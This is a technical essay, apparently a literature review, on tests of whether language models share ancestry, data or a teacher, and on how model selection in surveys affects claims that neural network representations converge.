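Unrelated models can have similar weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) studies residual networks, in which each block's output is added to its input. Training gives the product of a block's output and input weight matrices a large component along the identity matrix, the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. Thakur and Khoury found this component in all six language model families they examined, so it is a regularity of trained networks and not evidence of shared descent. In a lineage test based on it alone, a random related pair looked more alike than a random unrelated pair with probability 0.417, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

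Their solution is to subtract the common component and compare what remains:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I

where tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is the number of rows, and I is the identity matrix. In small GPT-2-style models, this reduced the average similarity between unrelated networks from 0.027 to 0.0015. The resulting score separated all the fine-tuned, pruned and otherwise modified descendants from unrelated models and from students distilled into fresh weights.

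But the 45 pairs in that test came from only three original models. Thakur and Khoury point out that the effective sample size for calibrating such a test depends on the number of independent original models, not the number of pairs. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) studied more than 110 pairs of open models. They report that one summary of the weights distinguishes separately trained models, but that telling close relatives apart requires finer comparisons.

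### Traces of the training order

A test can also work without one model's weights if the other model's developer kept a record of its training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test, which relies on language models memorizing recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones.

Suppose Alice trained a model on randomly shuffled data and suspects that Bob's model descends from it. She takes a sample of her training examples and measures the probability Bob's model assigns to each one. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so she compares these probabilities with those from a model known to be unrelated to hers. She then correlates the results with the examples' positions in her training run. An unrelated model would assign higher probabilities to examples late in Alice's shuffle only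 by chance, so the p-value is exact here too.

The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but Alice can detect them by using many examples. With a million examples, a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard errors from zero. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models and obtained p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six cases. The three weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting the original training text.

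The main obstacle is access. Alice needs her training data in the order she used it, and few developers publish this. She also needs the probabilities that Bob's model assigns to her examples, although she can estimate them by sampling its answers.

If Alice has only text that Bob published, she can test it in two ways. She can check whether its phrases match later parts of her training data more often than earlier parts, which takes at least several hundred thousand tokens of text. Or she can repeat the last part of her training several times with the data reshuffled, and test whether Bob's text is more probable under her original model than under the retrained ones. This second test can work with a few hundred tokens, but the retraining takes a lot of compute. In experiments with small models, it also lost its statistical power after Bob had fine-tuned on as little as 1% as much data as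 Alice used in her original run.

The training-order test detects a shared corpus only if the models also saw the data in the same order. Pythia-6.9b and its "deduped" version were trained on nearly the same text in different orders, and the test did not detect a relationship. But Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters all had extremely low p-values when tested against a single training order, because they were all trained on the Pile in that order. Each was trained separately, so a positive result can come from a shared data order rather than inherited weights.

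The same method uncovered an apparent labelling error. Pythia-2.8b-deduped was supposedly trained on the version of the Pile without duplicates, but its probabilities correlated with the order of the original Pile (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰) and showed no correlation with the order of the deduplicated version. A researcher who compared it with Pythia-2.8b to study the effect of duplicates was probably comparing two models trained on the same text in the same order.

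### Family trees from sampled text

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) builds family trees of models from short samples of their text, using methods from population genetics. It treats each prompt as a gene and each possible continuation as an allele, or variant of that gene. The prompts are fragments of mathematical solutions or computer code. The standard set-up samples 32 continuations for each of 128 prompts and compares only their first four characters, so that continuations from models with different tokenizers can still match.

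The similarity of two models is

S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²)

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to a continuation, and each sum covers all prompts and continuations. For example, suppose there is one prompt, which one model continues with "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" 20% of the time, while the other is split evenly. S is then 0.5/√(0.68 × 0.5), or about 0.86. The distance between the models is −log S, which is about 0.15. A standard algorithm called neighbour joining turns the distances between all the models into a tree.

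Yax and colleagues checked PhyloLM on nine documented models from the Mistral family. Five were at the ends of their branches, and the other four were their ancestors. Given only the first five, PhyloLM recovered the correct tree from the mathematics prompts. With the code prompts, it found the right branches but put the root in the wrong place. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since there are only 15 ways to connect five models in an unrooted tree of this kind.

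The algorithm assumes that all common ancestors are extinct, as they usually are in biology. Mistral 7B, the ancestor of OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr 7B, is still available, so a tree that includes it will show it at the end of its own branch, like a cousin of its descendants. Yax and colleagues therefore advise readers to look at the distances between models and not to treat each fork as a real event. This kind of tree also cannot represent a model with two parents, such as a merge of two models or a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's answers.

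Neighbour joining produces a tree from any set of distances, whatever caused them. When Yax and colleagues applied PhyloLM to 111 open models and 45 closed ones, most families formed clear clusters. But OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were mixed together, although they come from different organisations. Yax and colleagues attribute this to training data, because all three were trained on versions of Common Crawl. The distances also predicted benchmark scores, with an average correlation of 0.68 between predicted and actual scores for families left out of the fitting. The distances therefore contain information about ability as well as ancestry, and two unrelated models could be close together because they are good at the same things.

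### Identifying a teacher afterwards

A student model trained from fresh weights will look unrelated to its teacher in weight tests, even if it learned everything from the teacher's answers. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim et al., 2026) introduces SCOUT, a method meant to identify the teacher from writing style. SCOUT needs only the answers that the student and a list of candidate teachers give to the same prompts.

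SCOUT replaces each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and counts sequences of three to five of these labels. It averages the counts for each candidate and discards the sequences that all candidates use about equally. It measures how far the student's counts are from each candidate's average. Some candidates write in a generic style close to everyone's, so SCOUT adjusts each distance by subtracting the typical distance between that candidate and the others, then dividing by the spread of those distances. The candidate with the lowest score is the most likely teacher, but if the runner-up is too close, SCOUT can return no answer.

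Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 12 public models descended from two small Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. The 12 models had since been trained further by other groups, ten of them without any more answers from R1. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all 12, but not of either original Qwen model. It worked with both everyday conversation and mathematics prompts. It did better than *TokenPrint*'s comparison of next-token lists, which could not clearly identify DeepSeek's students. But the 12 models have only two parents and one teacher, so they provide much less evidence than 12 separate cases of distillation would.

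In a more varied test, the researchers trained two groups of 19 small student models on answers from three known teacher models, one group on mathematics and the other on conversation. SCOUT identified the teacher of 18 students in the mathematics group and 15 in the conversation group. When the true teacher was not on the list of candidates, it never named a teacher.

Jang and colleagues warn against treating the result as proof of distillation. A low score shows only that a model's writing is unusually similar to one candidate's, compared with the others on the list. Adding the teacher's close relatives to the list sharply reduced the method's accuracy, and later training on another model's answers could hide the original teacher. One of the candidates may therefore be the teacher even if the result is negative.

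### What each test can establish

| Test | What it requires | Shared weights | Shared data | Shared teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering test (Zhu and colleagues) | Weights of two models with one architecture | Yes, with an exact p-value | No | No |
| Double-matching test (Zhu and colleagues) | Weights of both models | Yes, without an exact guarantee | No | No |
| Corrected weight products (Thakur and Khoury) | Weights of two residual networks of the same size | Yes, given unrelated models for comparison | No | No |
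| Training-order test (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | One model's ordered training data, and probabilities or text from the other | Yes, unless a shared data order explains the result | Only if the order is shared too | Not tested |
| PhyloLM (Yax and colleagues) | Sampled text from both models | Suggestive only | Suggestive only | Not tested |
| SCOUT (Jang and colleagues) | Text from the model and the candidate teachers | No | No | Likely teacher, if it is on the list |

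None of these tests can show that two models were trained on the same corpus in different orders, so researchers still depend on documentation to find out.

### Why a pass is not independent evidence

Zhu and colleagues' two OLMo models correctly passed the tests of independent initialisation, but only their starting weights were independent. They had the same architecture, tokenizer and training data. If both developed a medical neuron, the shared training data could explain it, as it could for any other two seeds trained on the same data.

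The weight tests help a researcher count lineages, but they don't estimate the correlation between lineages, which also affects the effective sample size. The 21 Llama-7B models belong to six lineages. If the correlation between lineages is 0.1, one model from each lineage would give an effective sample size of 4.0. If it is 0.5, the same six models would give only 1.7. The weight tests' p-values would look the same in both cases.

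Unless someone has shuffled the hidden units, a high p-value is good evidence that two models had separate starting weights, because the faster reordering test detected every related pair among the 21 models by a very large margin.

### Ancestry or convergence

Similar outputs are a much less reliable sign of ancestry than similar weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested Pythia-1.4b with another team's method, which scores how often two models produce the same tokens. Pythia-1.4b scored 0.77 with one of its own fine-tuned descendants and 0.80 with Pythia-1.4b-deduped, which was trained separately on nearly the same text. The method would have wrongly classified the two separately trained models as related (p ≈ 0.00001). Ten models from other developers scored between 0.49 and 0.65. Zhu and colleagues found that the predictions of CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2, differed more from Llama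 2's than those of two unrelated models did.

Shared data probably explains the high score of the two Pythia models, but convergence could produce the same pattern. A researcher who drops models from a sample because their outputs are too similar could therefore be discarding evidence for universality, while one who keeps them could be counting related models as independent confirmations.

The best evidence of ancestry comes from details that have no effect on how well a model works, such as how its hidden units are numbered, or whether it assigns slightly higher probability to documents that came late in another model's randomly shuffled training data. Two models are very unlikely to agree on thousands of such details unless they share some history. Writing habits are weaker evidence because they are less arbitrary, and because a model could pick up R1's style from R1 answers posted online.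 If both models are closed, outsiders can see neither their weights nor the order of their training data, so they can only compare outputs.

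## What surveys of many models say about networks in general

Including more developers in a comparison reduces the influence of any one lineage, so the broadest claims of universality rest on surveys of dozens of models. But researchers have to pick those models from the ones that exist, and their choices affect what they can conclude about other networks.

### The models behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

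*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* makes the broadest of these claims. It proposes that networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Its experiments used two collections of existing models, one of which contains 78 vision models.

| Models | Number | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, from tiny to giant | 17 | Several objectives, including classification and matching images to captions |
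| ResNet-50 networks | 11 | One dataset each: ImageNet, a collection of places, nine synthetic collections |
| ResNet-18 networks | 49 | One dataset each: part of ImageNet, the same places, 47 other realistic or synthetic collections |
| ResNet-50 network with random weights | 1 | None |

The researchers tested every model on 19 classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best model's performance. Models that solved more tasks agreed more with one another about which of 1,000 photographs were nearest neighbours. The paper concludes that strong models resemble one another more than weak models do.

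The weak models may have differed from one another simply because their training data and designs did. Each of the 60 trained ResNets had a different training dataset or design, and many of the datasets contained only synthetic images. A network trained without photographs will probably do badly on tasks about photographs and also group them oddly. The vision transformers, which probably include most of the strong models, share one general architecture and belong to a few families, with several sizes in each. Some of the trend could therefore come from strong models having more in common to begin with.

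The second collection is used to test agreement between language and vision. It pairs 12 language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) with the 17 vision transformers, for 204 pairs. The language models processed Wikipedia captions and the vision models processed the matching images. The better a language model predicted text, the more the nearest neighbours in its representations matched those in the vision models' representations. The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers leave open whether the gap is noise or real disagreement.

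All 12 language models are transformers that predict the next token, and two of the three families were deliberately built and trained in nearly the same way, since OpenLLaMA is an open reproduction of LLaMA. Some of the vision models are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so they started from its weights. CLIP is not a purely visual model because it learned from images paired with captions. The CLIP models agreed best with the language models, and their agreement fell after fine-tuning on image classification, so exposure to captions probably explains part of that agreement.

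The 204 pairs also contain much less information than 204 independent observations. Suppose each score is the sum of a constant, an effect of the language model and an effect of the vision model, and both effects vary equally. The average over all pairs is then as precise as the average of about 14 independent scores (2/(1/12 + 1/17)). If the models within a family were interchangeable, the three language families were equal in size, and so were the five vision groups, the figure would be 3.75 (2/(1/3 + 1/5)).

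### Measuring the same models again

Gröger and colleagues reanalyzed these 204 pairs with their correction for chance. Besides width, they identified depth as a source of spurious similarity. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 12-layer and a 24-layer model have 288 possible pairs of layers, while two 40-layer models have 1,600, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance. The correction therefore repeats the whole search for the best pair of layers each time it shuffles the inputs.

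The correction weakened but did not eliminate the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models, which fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, a claim they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

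You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they connected all 1,024 items with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length. For each pair of models, they then counted how many of the 1,023 links the two trees shared. All 204 pairs scored above chance, and larger models generally scored higher. When You and colleagues also required the distances to match fairly closely, only about 6% of the agreement remained for both neighbours and trees.

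The loss of agreement on distances is convincing, but the tree is less global than it sounds. Ties aside, it links each item to its nearest neighbour, and those links make up at least half of the tree. This probably helps explain why the new measure correlates at 0.968 with nearest-neighbour overlap.

*Back into Plato's Cave* questions how much two models' agreement on nearest neighbours means when there are only 1,024 items to choose from. In a small collection, both models may match a car with some other vehicle because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make of car.

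To test this, the researchers searched for neighbours in collections of up to 15 million image-caption pairs. For one vision model (DINOv2) and one language model (OpenLLaMA-3B), the overlap between their ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew. That is still far above chance (less than one in a million), but the two models' closest neighbours almost never match. Agreement stayed stable when the neighbourhood was always 1% of the collection. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about 1%, so the local agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction may only reflect broad categories.

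Pairs of models with the same kind of input kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. One pair, OpenLLaMA-3B and OpenLLaMA-13B, comes from a single project, so their agreement is unsurprising. DINOv2 and CLIP are a better comparison because they were trained on different objectives.

Missing detail in the captions could explain some of the disagreement between images and text. The researchers therefore had a model write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Longer captions increased agreement at first, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Agreement about the full ordering of distances remained at 51% to 58% of the agreement between vision models.

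### A trend that newer models did not follow

The same paper tested whether the original trend predicts the behaviour of later models. The researchers measured 55 language models and picked out those that beat Llama 3 70B, the strongest in the original study, on at least one benchmark. They then extended the straight line fitted to the original models. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than their average agreement would have (R² between −1.75 and −0.58). The predictions were somewhat better when the researchers measured ability by text prediction (R² = 0.49) or by a test of everyday situations (R² = 0.30).

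Most surveys describe only the models they contain, so a test on models from outside the original sample is especially useful. This test changed only the language models, and using a fixed vision model could limit how far their agreement with it can rise. But the result was similar with all four sizes of DINOv2, and excluding models with instruction tuning or similar later training did not restore the trend.

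### A signal worth explaining

None of this reduces the agreement to nothing. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose an account of what models share. They write a model's representation of an input X as

f(X) = A(Z(X) ⊙ M(X)) + η

where Z(X) is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes X has, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Z is the same for every model. Each model has its own directions for the attributes (A), its own weights for how much they matter (M) and its own errors (η). Two inputs with many attributes in common will be close together in any good model, but their exact distance depends on A and M. This would explain why models agree about neighbours and disagree about distances.

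Bangachev and colleagues split activations into sparse features, which often matched better between image and text models than the original activations did. They also compared large language models with models that turn text into vectors. The two kinds of model matched more closely on common words than on rare ones, and the mismatch fell roughly as one over the square root of a word's frequency, just as sampling error falls with sample size.

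The result for common words suggests that models are estimating the same thing with varying precision. That thing could be the world or the text their corpora share. Tokenizers also tend to keep common words whole, which could make those words easier to represent consistently.

Bangachev and colleagues also argue that wide models really are more alike, because they have more room to keep the attributes' directions apart. This is probably not the main reason for the CKA trend, because the trend did not persist after Gröger and colleagues' correction, which removes only chance similarity.

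### The training objective and the test images

The original vision survey compared models on photographs of places, and other images might have ranked the models' similarity differently. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, calculated CKA for every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets, including flowers, aircraft, satellite images and medical scans. The pairs that were most alike on one dataset were mostly also the most alike on others, with an average correlation of 0.756 between datasets, but some datasets gave quite different results.

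Training objective had more effect than architecture or size on how stable the similarity between models was from one dataset to the next. Similarities were most stable among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, and least stable between supervised classifiers and models that learned from images and captions. The models trained with captions resembled one another most, though their similarities were less stable than those among self-supervised models.

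The training objective is therefore another shared cause to record, although Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate its effect from that of the training data. All nine models trained on ImageNet-21k were supervised classifiers, and the only models trained on the largest datasets were ones that used captions. The survey left out models trained on specialised or synthetic images. Its finding that training data matters little applies only to large, varied datasets, and a separate analysis found that less varied data did change the results.

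Ciernik and colleagues also found that how closely accurate models resemble one another depends on the dataset. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had low similarity, but on flowers and other narrow subjects, accurate models were more alike. The researchers suggest that varied photographs contain many clues a network could use, while telling similar flowers apart requires a more limited set of features.

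### Fourteen language models, counted by hand

A survey's list of models often shows how independent they are. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They group the 14 models in their core sample into eight families.

| Family | Models | Pairs within the family |
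|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen-2.5 with 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B parameters | 6 |
| Gemma | Gemma-1-2B, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B | 3 |
| LLaMA | LLaMA-3.2-3B, Nemotron-8B | 1 |
| SmolLM, Phi, Mistral, OLMo, InternLM | One each | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 10 |

Fourteen models make 14 × 13 / 2 = 91 pairs, so 10 pairs are within families and 81 are between them. By this count the sample is fairly diverse, but 14 models still don't amount to 14 independent ones. With the invented correlations used earlier, 0.8 within families and 0.1 between them, the effective sample size is

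14² / (14 + 2 × 10 × 0.8 + 2 × 81 × 0.1) = 196/46.2

or about 4.2. Taking only one model from each family would give 4.7. If the correlation between families is 0.5, both samples count as about 1.8 models.

The correlation between families therefore matters more here than the ten related pairs, and the table contains no information about it. All 14 models are instruction-tuned transformers, and most developers train on large amounts of web text. Models from different families can also share a teacher, which their family names may not show.

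Usama and Chang found that the models agreed more in earlier layers than in later ones. They split each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that language models encode questions in similar ways but reason about them differently.

CKA was also higher on questions that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830). But the difference was clear only for science questions and common misconceptions. It was negligible for everyday situations and reversed for mathematics. The scoring may also have missed some correct answers, since the 14B Qwen model scored lower (51.0%) than the 1.5B version (55.0%).

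### When untrained models agree more

Usama and Chang also ran the questions through random-weight versions of the 14 models. The average CKA between these untrained models was 0.864, compared with 0.612 between the trained ones. The overlap between nearest neighbours was also higher without training, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

A raw score of 0.6 or even 0.8 is no evidence that training made two models converge. Untrained models, which have learned nothing from any corpus or teacher, scored higher because they receive the same questions and have similar architectures. Shuffling the inputs would not remove this similarity, because two untrained networks that read the same questions are in fact related.

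Usama and Chang also attribute the agreement that remains after training to shared architecture and shared data statistics. The comparison doesn't establish this, because a similarity score measures how much two models agree, not what they agree about. Two untrained networks might agree because both preserve simple properties of a question, such as its length or its last few words. Training could replace much of that agreement with a smaller amount of agreement about meaning. Total agreement would then fall even though the models had converged on something new.

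CKA scores can also be high by chance. For two layers of random noise, each d numbers wide, CKA on n inputs is about d/(n + d). With 800 questions and a width of 4,096, which is common in models with 7 billion parameters, this is 0.84. Real activations are less evenly spread than noise, so their chance level is lower, but it may differ between trained and untrained networks. The neighbour scores are more reliable, since the overlap expected by chance with five neighbours is below 1%.

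Measured similarity also depends on the layer. Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.944 for the trained models' middle layers, higher than the average for the untrained models. They report 0.000 at the embedding layer, which they take as a sign that similarity comes from learned processing rather than overlapping tokenizers. But they measured activations only at the last token of each prompt. If every prompt ended with the same token, as formatted questions often do, the embedding would be identical for every question, leaving no variation for CKA to compare.

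*Displacement Geometry* and Cárdenas Piepereit report opposite results on how similar untrained networks are. An untrained baseline is useful only if it uses the same models, inputs, layers and score as the main comparison.

### How models enter a survey

Gröger et al. and You et al. improved the measurements, but their main analyses kept the original 204 pairs. Both teams also compared language models with video models and found similar patterns, so their results are not limited to still images. For the language models, Gröger et al. used the same three families, and You et al. added only one model, from the Gemma family, to the original 12.

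All these surveys drew on a small part of the range of possible networks. Researchers need a model's activations, so its weights usually have to be public. They also prefer models that work well. The language-vision comparison mainly used vision models that it describes as popular, and Ciernik and colleagues wanted general-purpose ones.

Computing limits narrow the choice further. Usama and Chang ran their core models on a single consumer graphics card in about 30 hours, and the 14B model already exceeded the card's memory. They ran two larger models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, on a separate server, but only to check one of their results.

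As Trott pointed out, even a survey of every public model would not represent all possible networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* acknowledges this problem. Developers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Designs also succeed partly because they suit the available chips, an effect known as the hardware lottery. Developers also copy successful recipes, and the best models may resemble one another for that reason.

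### Creating or hiding a trend

Selecting models by performance can make them appear to converge. Suppose a task has two solutions, A and B, and half of all networks learn each one. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, with an average of 60 for A and 55 for B.

- If a survey admits every network that scores above 50, 54% of its networks use A. Two networks picked at random have the same solution about 50% of the time.
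- If it admits only those above 65, 87% use A, and two random networks have the same solution 78% of the time.

The two surveys in this example differ only in their requirement for including a network, and no network changes its solution, so the surveys don't show that networks converge on A as they improve.

Whether the trend is evidence about networks in general depends on why A scores higher. If A captures the structure of the world better, the trend is close to what the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts. If A merely runs faster on current chips, so that developers can afford to train it for longer, the trend might disappear with different hardware. The same uncertainty applies to the finding that accurate language models make similar errors.

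Selection can also hide a real trend. Let r be the correlation between performance and similarity across all networks, and suppose a survey includes only strong ones, whose performance varies u times as much as in the whole population. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation in the survey will be

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.7 and u = 0.3, the correlation falls to 0.28, which a small survey could easily miss even though performance and similarity are closely related overall.

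*Back into Plato's Cave* selected its newer models for beating Llama 3 70B on some benchmark. A narrow range of performance could explain a weak correlation among them, but it does not readily explain the clearly negative R² values. A narrow range would leave the points scattered around the old line, and most of the newer models lie away from it.

### Four populations

A claim that "networks converge" could be about at least four populations, and each requires a different sample.

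| Population | A suitable sample | What existing samples support |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of one recipe with different seeds | Several seeds of that recipe | Estimates of how often a feature forms with that recipe |
| Current language models | Models from many lineages, including closed ones | Claims about open transformers of small or moderate size |
| All networks that solve a task | Networks with deliberately varied architectures, data and training methods | Counterexamples and a few cases of agreement, but no estimate of a rate |
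| All possible networks | None, without a rule for weighting them | Counterexamples only |

Seeds are the simplest case, because a researcher can draw as many as the budget allows and knows exactly how they were drawn.

The population of "current language models" is less clearly defined. Fine-tuned copies of a few base models will dominate it if every uploaded model counts equally, but a few closed models will probably dominate if models are weighted by use. A survey of 14 open models can reasonably support claims about similar open models, but it provides little direct evidence about much larger closed systems.

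The Platonic Representation Hypothesis comes closest to a claim about the third population. It argues that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so networks have fewer options as they become more general. It excludes special-purpose systems, which may find shortcuts that have little to do with reality. The claim therefore concerns any network that does many things well, but the evidence comes from networks that people happened to build and publish. The comparison of Pythia with Mamba goes somewhat beyond transformers, but it adds only one other architecture.

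The argument about tasks also doesn't guarantee that only one representation will remain. In clock arithmetic, millions of sets of winding numbers solve the same problem. Adding tasks may rule out many solutions and still leave many others.

The strong form of universality, that all possible networks have a given feature, is false because anyone can set a network's weights by hand so that it lacks the feature. A weaker claim, that most networks have the feature, needs a rule for how much each kind of network counts. Suppose a feature forms in 95% of transformers and 20% of networks with some other design. Then 88% of networks have the feature if transformers make up 90% of the population, but only 58% do if transformers make up half, and no experiment can decide which proportion is right to use.

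### Models that people actually build

A defender of these surveys could reply that engineers want to know whether a method that works on one model will work on the next, and have little use for claims about all possible networks. The next model will probably be another transformer trained on much the same text. If it is trained on the same corpus, any agreement between models that comes from the corpus will persist. The bias towards successful, popular models is then an advantage, since those are the models people use.

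This defends a limited claim well. A company that wants to reuse an interpretability tool doesn't need to know whether models agree because they learned about the same world, trained on the same web text or share an architecture. Measured similarity can also suggest where to start. If Usama and Chang are right about the stages of processing, findings about how models read a question should carry over to other models better than findings about how they produce an answer.

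The reason for the agreement matters, however, when recipes change. An engineer's population includes models that don't exist yet, and developers may give them new architectures, objectives or kinds of data. A pattern can fail even among language models, as it did when newer ones departed from the original trend. The closed models that matter most to many users may also differ from the open ones in the surveys. Only people with access to their activations, such as their developers, can check whether a finding still holds.

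## Which comparisons would test convergence more severely

Surveys have to take models as developers made them. Researchers can design more severe tests by training their own networks, or by choosing existing ones that differ in a particular way, so that the comparison would probably give a different result if universality were false.

### Severity and diverse evidence

In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) requires that evidence agree with a claim and that the test had a high probability of producing a result that agreed less well if the claim were false. Mayo calls this probability the severity of the test.

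Finding periodic patterns in another model's number embeddings barely tests convergence, because even counts of how often each number appears in the training text contain these patterns. Checking whether a linear classifier can predict a number's last digit from its embedding is a more severe test, because networks can fail it. Fu and colleagues' LSTM failed, as did their transformer trained on randomly drawn numbers.

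Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, asks how results add up when scientists detect the same thing in several ways. His main example is the motion that the botanist Robert Brown saw in pollen grains in water in 1827. Brown first suspected that the motion was peculiar to the plant he had used, so he tried pollen from others. Those grains moved too, but pollen might move because it comes from living things. He ruled that out when he saw the same motion in powdered minerals. Later experiments varied the liquid, the container and the lighting, and physicists concluded that invisible movements within the liquid caused the motion.

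On Schupbach's account, a new case makes the evidence more diverse if it can rule out an explanation that earlier cases left open. The result in the new case must be likely under the favoured explanation and unlikely under the rival, but the cases can otherwise be alike. Brown's experiments with pollen and with minerals were not statistically independent, since something in the water, for example, could have misled him in both. They were still diverse in Schupbach's sense, because the minerals could rule out an explanation specific to pollen. Training another seed on the same corpus is like testing another kind of pollen, because it can't rule out that the shared corpus produced the convergence.

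Ruling out a rival explanation raises the probability of universality more when that rival was more plausible. Suppose universality and shared data each have a probability of 40%, and all other explanations together have 20%. If a new result rules out shared data but fits the remaining explanations equally well, the probability of universality rises to 0.4/0.6, or 67%. If shared data had started at 10% and the other explanations at 50%, it would rise to 0.4/0.9, or 44%. When two comparisons take the same effort, it is better to run the one that could rule out the more plausible rival.

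Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts this account for experiments like Brown's but disputes it for many scientific models. If several models of an epidemic predict that a treatment will end it, the fact that the treatment works cannot by itself explain their agreement. The models would also have to give reliable results about the real epidemic. This objection affects the claim, which is part of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks agree because they represent reality correctly, but not claims about the networks themselves, since there the networks are the objects under study.

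### What a match is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. The probabilities in this table are invented and assume that one model already has the feature. The last two rows also assume that a match between two separate corpora has already occurred.

| New comparison | Chance of a match under universality | Chance of a match if shared data explain the feature | Ratio |
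|---|---|---|---|
| Same corpus, new seed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two separate corpora | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| The same two corpora again, new seeds | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| A third, unrelated corpus | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 |

A match across separate corpora multiplies the odds of universality by 4.5, while a match within one corpus leaves them unchanged. Under the shared-data explanation, the chance of a match across separate corpora is 0.2 rather than zero because both corpora might happen to contain the same cause, such as an unusually large share of medical text.

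A match in a second pair trained on the same two corpora would add little evidence. If shared data explain the feature, the first match suggests that both corpora contain the cause, so new seeds will probably produce the feature again. Together, the two matches multiply the odds by about 5, rather than the 20 that applying the factor of 4.5 twice would give. A third corpus is more useful because it may lack the cause. Its chance of a match under the shared-data explanation is higher than 0.2, since the first match makes the cause look more common, but a match would still bring the combined factor to about 10.

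Mayo warns against relying on such ratios alone, because they compare a claim with only one alternative. One white swan decisively favors "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it barely tests the 90% figure. The ratio of 4.5 likewise covers only one alternative, shared data. If a shared tokenizer were the real cause, the models would match with a probability of perhaps 0.9. The severity of the comparison is therefore 0.8 against shared data but only 0.1 against a shared tokenizer.

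Searching for matches causes the same problem across corpora as across seeds. If a researcher compares a thousand features that all depend on the data, about 200 will match anyway, and the ratio for each match is still 4.5. Many Bayesian statisticians hold that only the ratio matters once the data have been collected, and Mayo disagrees. The dispute matters less for planning a study, because both sides have reason to prefer comparisons whose results would differ under the rival explanations.

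### Crossing the causes

Networks could converge for five main reasons other than universality, because they may share initial weights, a teacher, a corpus, a tokenizer or an architecture. Researchers can remove the first two by starting every network from fresh random weights and using no teacher. They can vary the other three in a factorial design. With two versions of each, they would train networks with all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

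A factorial design uses runs more efficiently than starting from one recipe and changing one thing at a time. With 24 runs, it compares 12 networks trained on one corpus with 12 trained on the other, and the same runs provide equally large comparisons for the tokenizer and the architecture. Changing one thing at a time would divide the runs into four groups of six, and matching the factorial design's precision would take 48 runs.

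A factorial design can also show whether the effect of one cause depends on another. Fu and colleagues trained three architectures with two training algorithms each and scored how well a classifier could read the last digit.

| Architecture | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72.1 | 85.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 69.7 | 77.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 80.1 | 76.7 |

Mamba-2 does best with AdamW and the transformer with Muon. A researcher who used only one optimizer would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about which architecture favours the feature, although Mamba-2's gap is small and could be due to chance.

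In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained two kinds of convolutional network to name the shape, the texture or the colour in an image, with five runs for each combination of task and architecture. Each image showed one of ten shapes with one of ten textures in one of ten colours. They then measured how far two networks agreed about which images were alike. The task affected this agreement much more than the architecture did. Although they had learned from the same kind of image, networks trained on different tasks were less similar to each other than to untrained networks.

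*What, Where, and How* (2026) applied the same method to four combinations of model and programming language. The ranking of circuit overlaps was the same across models, but the amount of overlap differed. The ranking is therefore a better candidate for a general regularity than the amount.

### Known relatives as controls

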